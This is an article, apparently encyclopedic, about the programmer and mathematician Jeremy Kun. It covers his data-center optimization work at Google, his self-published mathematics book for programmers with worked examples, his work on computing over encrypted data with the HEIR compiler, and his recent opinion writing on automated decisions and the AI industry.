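Solvers also stop once they can prove that a plan is within a chosen margin of the best possible. If a plan cost a billion dollars, a margin of 0.01% would be \$100,000, enough to allow many silly decisions about cheap parts. The teams responsible for those parts complained, and Kun thought they were right. Narrowing the margin further amounts to an exhaustive search, so his team divided the problem and solved the pieces separately, for instance planning a building before its racks. This gave up the guarantee of the best overall plan, since an early decision can rule out a better choice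 later.

### Bad data

Kun nevertheless considered the optimization one of the few exciting parts of the job. In *Math Versus Data*, Kun (2019) complained that the hard part was getting data. Other people promised data that never arrived, and features his team had built for them went to waste.

When data are wrong in a known way, a mathematician can often compensate by adding a constraint to the model. Kun did this a few times and said it caused months of delay. Such fixes interact with the rest of the model and fail in unexpected cases, often just before a deadline. They also make the results harder to explain to the people who rely on them.

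In *Modeling state in linear programs* (2021), Kun gives an example of how such a fix goes wrong. A warehouse has 100 bananas in January and orders for 200, perhaps because somebody forgot to mark an order as canceled. New bananas take a month to arrive, so no plan can fill the orders, and the solver would stop without producing one. To avoid this, modelers add a "slack variable", an imaginary supply penalized so heavily that the solver uses it only as a last resort.

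Suppose 500 bananas arrive the next month. There are two places to put the imaginary supply:

- In the stock count, 100 imaginary bananas bring the total up from −100 to 0, and the delivery then brings it to 500. If the January orders were real, though, customers are still owed 100 of those bananas, and the solver may promise them to someone else.
- In the rule that stock must not fall below zero, the slack lets the count drop to −100, and the delivery brings it to 400.

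The second choice is safer because nobody yet knows whether the orders are real, but the first looks more natural, especially to someone trying to correct bad data. Kun had mistakenly made the first choice himself and had missed the same mistake when reviewing colleagues' work.

By June 2019 Kun was deleting features that had no data to support them, even half-finished ones, and resisting new ones until the data existed. He wanted the system to check its inputs strictly and, if they failed, to do less or nothing and alert the data's owners. He also wanted the owners to have a tool that ran the same checks. For six months his team had removed more code than it added. But he wasn't happy, and he wondered what Google's savings were for. He wrote that he would be bored without two internal side projects.

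In 2020 Kun worked on a tool for explaining why a solver had chosen a particular plan (Kun, 2025). Users could change a limit or a cost, solve the program again and compare the two plans. The tool used labels for location, product and time to group thousands of small differences into a few that an expert could understand. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a similar system that used a language model to turn plain questions into structured queries. Kun thought this was a great use of language models, but was amused that his version was "basically not publishable" without one. A reader of his post doubted this, since people working on related kinds of solvers must publish somewhere.

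By the end of 2020, Kun had concluded that a business can rarely justify sophisticated mathematics at the start of a project. It becomes worthwhile when a system already exists, improving it is both hard and valuable, and its users can ignore the details. Program managers at Google often could not ignore the details. When Kun told them that a system minimized cost, they asked for a special case to favor some option, which defeats the purpose. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, meets all of Kun's conditions. Other search engines already existed, better ranking was difficult and lucrative, and one sentence can explain the idea: a page ranks high if many highly ranked pages link to it.

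Kun was generalizing mainly from two employers, and he allowed for exceptions such as auctions, where mathematics can shape the design from the start. He called his last six months in planning the best, because by then he had more engineers and people were listening to his ideas. He gave the savings he had helped achieve as "\$xxxM per year", omitting the digits. In 2022 he moved to Google's work on encrypted data.

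### *A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics*

Kun spent four years writing *A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics*, starting during his doctorate, and self-published it on December 1, 2018. The book is for programmers who want to learn mathematics. In his announcement, Kun argued that they have a head start because many mathematical ways of thinking already appear in programming or are easy to explain by comparison with it.

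The technical chapters cover subjects such as sets, graphs, calculus and linear algebra. Each ends with a program that uses the mathematics, including a neural network and an economics algorithm that led to a Nobel prize. Essays on mathematical culture appear between the technical chapters. One of Kun's themes is that compact notation saves effort only for people who already know the basic ideas, whereas good programmers try to write code that anyone can follow. A programmer new to mathematics may therefore find a formula much harder to read than a program. The last essay, which Kun (2020) also published as *Musings on a New Interface for Mathematics*, considers how software might take mathematics beyond paper and the chalkboard.

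The chapter on polynomials is a good example of Kun's method. Its main theorem is that exactly one polynomial of degree at most $n$ passes through any $n+1$ points with different $x$-values. *A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics* (2019), a statistician's review on the blog Aliquote, describes how Kun starts with a single point and works up to the general formula

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{n} y_i \prod_{j\ne i}\frac{x-x_j}{x_i-x_j}.$$

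For one point, the constant $y_0$ is enough. With more points, the formula adds one term for each. The term for point $i$ equals $y_i$ at $x_i$ and zero at every other point, so the terms don't disturb one another. For the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 6), the three terms are

$$(x-2)(x-3),\qquad -3(x-1)(x-3),\qquad 3(x-1)(x-2),$$

and they add up to $x^2-2x+3$. No other polynomial of degree 2 or less will do. If there were two, their difference would be zero at all three points, but a polynomial of degree 2 or less that is not zero everywhere has at most two zeros.

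The chapter then turns the formula into Python code and applies it to secret messages. Cryptographers use the theorem to share a secret, for example. In the polynomial above, let the secret be the value at $x=0$, which is 3, and give each of three people one of the points. Together they can recover the polynomial and the secret. Any two of them learn nothing certain, because for every possible secret there is a polynomial that fits their two points. (Practical versions use remainders after division by a prime number, so that two people can't narrow down the possibilities either.)

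Elsewhere Kun uses a picture to show that the number of pairs among $n$ objects is $1+2+\dots+(n-1)$. He draws a triangle of that many balls above a row of $n$ squares, with two diagonals running down from each ball to two of the squares. Each pair of squares is connected to exactly one ball, so there are as many pairs as balls. For seven objects, there are 21 pairs.

### Sales and readers

The book sold 6,189 copies in its first month and more than 11,000 in its first year, according to Kun's *A Good Year for A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics* (2019). By late 2019 sales had settled at about 200 a month. Kun had joked that he would call the project a failure if it sold fewer than a thousand copies. In the first year he earned at least \$15 a copy, or more than \$165,000, and spent about \$4,500, not counting his time. He did little marketing beyond a mailing list and a small Google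 advertising campaign, and suspected that most sales came from people who found his blog while searching for mathematical topics. In late 2020 he was considering writing full time (*Some book ideas*, 2020).

Kun used more than 200 corrections and comments from readers for the second edition of May 2020. *Second Edition of A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics* (Kun, 2020) also lists new exercises, a few rewritten proofs and appendices on notation, elementary logic and further reading. He told owners of the first edition that they probably didn't need the second. Readers can pay what they want for the ebook, with \$20 suggested. The ebook comes only as a PDF, which Gumroad's sales page, *A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics*, attributes to the amount of mathematical typesetting.

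The most common complaint Kun reports is that the book assumes too much. One Amazon reviewer said it felt "more like a refresher than an introduction", and another said the difficulty rises quickly. A customer review on the reseller Desertcart praises the book as a guide to mathematical culture and notation but objects that Kun sometimes presents more than 20 proofs in 40 pages without a line of code. Readers also wanted solutions to the exercises and a version for e-readers. Kun broadly agreed with his critics but said he had no plans to change any of this. The second edition's appendix on logic helps a little with the first complaint.

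The most detailed praise isn't evidence against that complaint. The Aliquote reviewer, who liked the balance of accessibility and precision, was already a statistician. BIT-101's review, *A Programmer's Introduction to Mathematics*, is more relevant because the reviewer, a self-taught programmer, had never finished a calculus course. He understood the polynomial formula, wrote his own version in another programming language and then used a formula from Wikipedia to draw a kind of fractal he had known about since the 1990s. He had downloaded the ebook for free and went back to pay for it before finishing the first chapter. But he wrote the review while reading the second, so he couldn't have reached the harder material yet.

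Even a few chapters can be useful, though. One of Kun's colleagues at Google, an excellent engineer with little interest in mathematics, had to make sense of an integer linear program his team was responsible for. He told Kun that the book's opening chapters helped him read the symbols and understand the model, and he later began designing his own models.

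## Computing on encrypted data and recent writing, 2022–2026

In May 2022 Kun joined the Google team working on fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which means computing on data without decrypting it. The year before, his new colleague Shruthi Gorantala and her collaborators had released a tool that converts programs written in a subset of C++ into programs that run on encrypted data. Kun explained his move in *Career update*. Researchers had found in 2009, around the time he discovered mathematics, that FHE was possible, and he thought it was at last close to practical. He also wanted work with a clearer purpose. The only realistic reason he could see for making online services extremely reliable was to "keep people shopping on Black Friday", whereas FHE could eventually make all computation private by default.

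### Messages hidden in noise

All modern FHE schemes hide messages in random noise. Kun (2024), in *A High-Level Technical Overview of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describes the simplest version, which uses a problem called Learning With Errors. The secret key $s$ is a list of zeros and ones, perhaps 800 of them. To encrypt a message $m$, a program picks a fresh list $a$ of random numbers and computes

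$$(a,\; a\cdot s + m + e),$$

where $a\cdot s$ is the sum of the random numbers at the positions where the key has a 1, and $e$ is a small random error. This pair is the ciphertext, the encrypted form of the message. The message sits in the leading digits, so a small error disturbs only the trailing ones.

In a toy example, the key is (1, 0, 1) and the message goes in the hundreds digit. Encrypting 3 starts with three random numbers, say 37, 52 and 81. The 1s in the key pick out the first and third, which add up to 118, and adding 300 for the message and 4 for noise gives 422. Anyone with the key can subtract 118 from 422, round 304 to 300 and read off the 3. Encrypting 2 with the random numbers 12, 40 and 25 and noise of 7 gives 12 + 25 + 200 + 7 = 244.

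A server without the key can add these two ciphertexts entry by entry to get 49, 92, 106 and a total of 666. The key's owner then subtracts 49 + 106 = 155, rounds 511 to 500 and reads off 5, which is 3 + 2. The noise has grown to 11. If it reached 50, rounding could give the wrong answer.

Without the noise, an attacker who collected enough ciphertexts could find the key by solving linear equations. Kun wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to find the key in polynomial time when the noise was present.

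Multiplying ciphertexts is more complicated and roughly multiplies their noise. In one program Kun worked on, each 32-bit number held a three-bit message, which left 29 bits for noise. The noise started at about 12 bits. One multiplication doubled that to 24 and each addition raised it by about one more bit, so the program could do one multiplication and about five additions before the message was lost.

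To keep computing, a program needs bootstrapping, which resets the noise. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise, and the server never sees the message. This requires the extra assumption that it is safe to hand over a key encrypted this way. Bootstrapping is also slow, taking milliseconds in some schemes and seconds to minutes in others.

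Schemes that bootstrap quickly, such as CGGI, usually put one small number in each ciphertext. They can apply a lookup table to the number while resetting its noise, which suits programs with many comparisons. BGV and CKKS put thousands of numbers in one ciphertext and operate on all of them at once, which suits machine learning. Their bootstrapping is slow, so programmers usually keep chains of multiplications short and choose encryption settings that leave room for all the noise.

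An encrypted program cannot stop early on easy inputs, because its running time would reveal something about the data. It must therefore compute both branches of every "if" and run every loop to its maximum length. Kun estimated that evaluating an encrypted program one logic gate at a time on an ordinary processor is at least a million times slower than running it unencrypted.

### A compiler for encrypted programs

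Apple, Microsoft and Google all use homomorphic encryption in deployed systems. But Ali, Choi and colleagues wrote in *HEIR* (2025) that, to their knowledge, every publicly described system relied on hand-optimized code, needed a team of cryptography experts to build and did only fairly simple computations.

Neural networks are hard to run on encrypted data because they use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while CKKS can only add and multiply. A programmer has to approximate ReLU with a polynomial, and an accurate approximation needs many multiplications. ResNet, an image-recognition network, is one example. In the best encrypted version Kun knew of in 2024, each ReLU used up all the room for noise, so the program had to bootstrap after every layer. It took about an hour to classify 50 images.

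Most earlier compilers handled only one encryption scheme or only neural networks, and researchers could seldom reuse parts of one in another. The translator that Gorantala's team released in 2021 was more general, but it tended to take hours on modest-sized programs. In August 2023 Kun's team announced a new compiler, HEIR (Homomorphic Encryption Intermediate Representation). Kun said he would work on it "as long as Google is willing to pay me to do so".

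Asra Ali, Jaeho Choi, Bryant Gipson, Shruthi Gorantala, Jeremy Kun, Wouter Legiest, Lawrence Lim, Alexander Viand, Meron Zerihun Demissie and Hongren Zheng wrote the 2025 paper. Their names are in alphabetical order, so Kun's position does not indicate his share of the work. Bian and colleagues had published a different FHE compiler, also named HEIR, in 2024.

HEIR is an extension of MLIR, an open-source framework for building compilers. A programmer can write a function in a restricted form of Python and mark which inputs are secret. HEIR then translates it in stages, each closer to the encrypted operations that will run:

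1. The program starts as ordinary arithmetic with labels on the secret values, so MLIR's existing optimizations still work.
2. For vector schemes, HEIR decides where each number goes in the ciphertexts and rewrites the program using the operations that those ciphertexts allow.
3. It replaces these with the operations of a particular scheme, such as BGV or CKKS.
4. It produces code for an existing encryption library, or continues down to the polynomial arithmetic inside the scheme.

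Hardware designers need the choice at the end because some chips take a whole encrypted multiplication as one instruction, while Intel's HERACLES works on the underlying polynomials.

HEIR makes many decisions that an expert would otherwise make by hand, including when to relinearize. Multiplying two vector ciphertexts gives a result with three parts instead of two, and relinearization, a slow operation, brings it back to two. If a program adds several products together, it can add first and relinearize once. HEIR looks for the best places to relinearize with an integer linear program, the kind of model Kun had used to plan data centers.

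Another decision is how much room to leave for noise. Too much slows the whole program, and too little gives wrong answers. For BGV, Ali and colleagues offer several ways to estimate the noise. One assumes the worst case at every multiplication and leaves a lot of unused room. Another uses statistics and often comes within a few bits of the true figure, but its estimate can be too low. Because the estimate and the best settings depend on each other, HEIR starts with cautious settings, estimates the noise and then tightens the settings.

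CKKS users must still supply some of the settings, and anyone who wants a function approximated must choose the polynomial's degree and the range over which the approximation should be accurate. If a loop's number of iterations depends on secret data, the programmer must state the maximum.

### Adding eight numbers

The second stage arranges the encrypted data. For example, a ciphertext might have eight slots that hold the numbers 1 to 8. A program can add or multiply two such ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate one, which shifts every number by the same distance and wraps those that leave one end around to the other. It can't pick out a single number or shuffle the slots freely. Kun (2024), in *Packing Matrix-Vector Multiplication in Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, calls this the essential problem of arranging encrypted data, because programs run slow operations just to line numbers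 up.

An ordinary loop would add the numbers one at a time. Here that takes seven rotations, one to bring each of the other numbers into line with the first. Rotating by 4, 2 and 1, and adding the result each time, takes only three:

| Step | Contents of the slots |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Rotate by 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Add to the starting row | 6, 8, 10, 12, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
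| Rotate by 2 | 10, 12, 6, 8, 10, 12, 6, 8 |
| Add to the previous sum | 16, 20, 16, 20, 16, 20, 16, 20 |
| Rotate by 1 | 20, 16, 20, 16, 20, 16, 20, 16 |
| Add to the previous sum | 36, 36, 36, 36, 36, 36, 36, 36 |

After each addition, every slot holds the sum of twice as many of the original numbers, so adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten rotations instead of 1,023. This matters because rotations and multiplications require more computation than any other operation except bootstrapping.

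In an example from Ali and colleagues, HEIR finds this pattern when given a plain loop that multiplies two lists of eight numbers in pairs and adds the products. HEIR replaces the loop with one multiplication of whole ciphertexts followed by rotations of 4, 2 and 1. It then blanks all the slots but one and uses a fourth rotation to move the answer to the front.

### Who uses it

Ali and colleagues, who develop HEIR, judge that it is "emerging as the de facto HE compiler" in research and industry. HEIR adds 88 passes (steps that analyze or rewrite a program) to the 237 that came with MLIR, including the complete functionality of an earlier compiler called HECO. This is evidence of how much the compiler covers, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

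The links to hardware are better evidence. HEIR had initial connections to Google's machine-learning chips and to accelerators from Intel, Niobium, Belfort and Optalysys, whose chip computes with light. The company Cornami used HEIR internally. But two of the authors worked at Intel and at Belfort's partner university in Leuven, so not all of these groups were independent of the project. An industry consortium on FHE hardware considered HEIR an excellent candidate for a standard it wanted to set.

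Ali and colleagues name one academic project that uses HEIR, COATL, and mention others not yet published. COATL's developers built on HEIR to find better lookup tables for CGGI. They combine several encrypted inputs into one number before looking it up, and they used HEIR's tools both to prepare their circuits and as a baseline for comparison. The HEIR paper includes worked examples, such as the standard AES cipher and a two-layer neural network, but it gives no running times for the compiled programs, so it doesn't show how close they come to the speed of an expert's code.

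In *Frequently Asked Questions about FHE*, Kun (2025) wrote that the technology had not yet found its killer app. He expected demand where the law requires such protection, where a company fears its insiders, or where privacy concerns prevent a service from existing. But he thought most companies would not want to give up analyzing their users' data. He considered computing on the user's own device the best option for privacy when the device can do the work.

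Facial recognition on encrypted images already took only a few seconds on a powerful graphics chip, though Kun thought this still required a team of experts. He did not expect encrypted large language models to be practical until "maybe 2030 or 2035", and he wasn't sure they would ever outperform a model running on the user's device. In 2022 he had written that FHE would soon be ready for production.

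### Teaching posts and a second book

Much of Kun's blog since 2022 has covered subjects he needed for this job. From August 2023 to August 2024 he published 13 tutorials on MLIR, partly to prepare newcomers to work on HEIR. The reader builds a small compiler for polynomial arithmetic, and each article comes with its code changes, ordered for reading. Kun also reports in *Shortform Posts* that he contributed a tutorial to MLIR's own documentation, spoke about HEIR at a conference in Sofia and hosted a workshop at Google's Portland office in July 2025.

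His posts on encryption are similarly practical. He began his 2024 overview by warning that he was not an expert and had published no original research in the field. That September, he explained the Halevi–Shoup method for multiplying an unencrypted matrix by an encrypted list of numbers, which HEIR also uses. The method stores the matrix by its diagonals, wrapping around the edge where necessary. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). To multiply it by the encrypted list (5, 6), the program multiplies the first diagonal by (5, 6) slot by slot, giving (5, 24), and the second by the rotated list (6, 5), giving (12, 15). Adding the results gives the correct product, (17, 39), without extracting any individual encrypted number. *Bicyclic Matrix-Matrix Multiplication in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2025) covers a newer method for multiplying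 two matrices.

On April 29, 2026, Kun began a series of articles that builds CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme, from scratch. CKKS works with approximate decimal numbers and treats encryption noise as another rounding error, so encrypting a number and immediately decrypting it gives a slightly different number. Two years earlier, he had called CKKS the one he understood least of the four main schemes. The first article explains how to turn a list of numbers into a polynomial before encryption. It was still the latest entry on his *homomorphic encryption* page in August.

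His second book, *Practical Math for Programmers*, has taken longer than the first. He began serious work on it in May 2021. Kun (2022), in *My next book will be Practical Math for Programmers*, traced the idea to his frustration with academics who oversell their papers as "widely applicable". The subtitle describes the book as a tour of mathematics in production software. Two chapters are about the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals, and he planned a closing essay on ethics that would include his objections to blockchain work. In July 2026 Kun's website still described the book as in progress and listed him as a staff software engineer on Google's FHE team, called Phazon.

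### Automated decisions and AI

Kun's longest recent piece on automated decisions is a review of *The Irrational Decision: How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*, published in March 2026 by Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Recht argues that people overuse formal rationality, for instance when they treat statistical tests as the only route to medical knowledge. He thinks mathematical optimization suits a problem only if success is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, and if the people concerned agree that such a solution is good enough. He argues that moral values and human expertise should decide the rest. Kun (2026) largely agreed in his review, *The Irrational Decision*.

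Kun mainly objected that this has little to do with computers. Most of Recht's targets are policies, such as school closures during the pandemic, cancer screening rules and "nudges" from behavioral economics. Kun thought all of Recht's examples of failure could have happened with pencil and paper. Even the matching of doctors with hospitals, a success that Recht praises, ran for nearly 50 years without a computer. Organizers did it in one seven-hour day of phone calls.

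Kun objected to Recht's choice of examples more than to his argument, and suggested better ones from research on fairness in machine learning. Researchers in that field have studied programs that predict who will reoffend or where police should patrol. Kun, who had worked on fairness as a student, thought Recht mentioned this research only briefly and slightly dismissively. He believed its case studies would have supported Recht's argument by connecting it directly to computers and showing how values can shape policy on automation.

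Kun also doubted that one can simply apply more computing power once a problem can be stated as optimization, which he took Recht to imply. Compilers are his counterexample. Speed, memory and power use are all measurable, yet nobody optimizes a whole program at once as one would a linear program, because users won't wait that long for it to compile. Engineers divide the work into passes and rely mostly on rules of thumb.

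In April 2026, Kun wrote that he would have put more blame on corrupt politics and on companies that pursue growth at any cost. In the same passage he mocked "AI barons" for repeatedly promising that artificial general intelligence was six months away. He named no executives and cited no forecasts, so the remark is hard to check.

That February, he had explained his distrust of the industry in the newsletter Halfspace. He argued that employers resent depending on workers' skills and have therefore raced to replace the workers with language models. He also argued that the way companies use the models disrupts energy markets, worsens climate change and makes people "stupider and more suicidal". The newsletter is an opinion piece and gives no data for these claims. But Kun called the technology itself "technically very cool", and thought attitudes might be different if people had had ten more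 years to experiment with small models. Instead, investors needed revenue before the technology was ready. The only exception to this pattern he could think of was 3D printing, which failed to grow explosively and settled into modest usefulness.

An earlier newsletter, *Technology as Power Transfer* (Kun, 2024), made a related case against cryptocurrency. It argued that without banks to reverse fraudulent payments, people would have to judge the safety of transactions for themselves. Those with technical skills would gain power, and everyone else would have to trust them. Kun wrote that the same idea applied to language models but left the details for another time. The titles and opening lines of his newsletters and posts from 2023 to mid-2026 include nothing on AI safety or AI coding tools.
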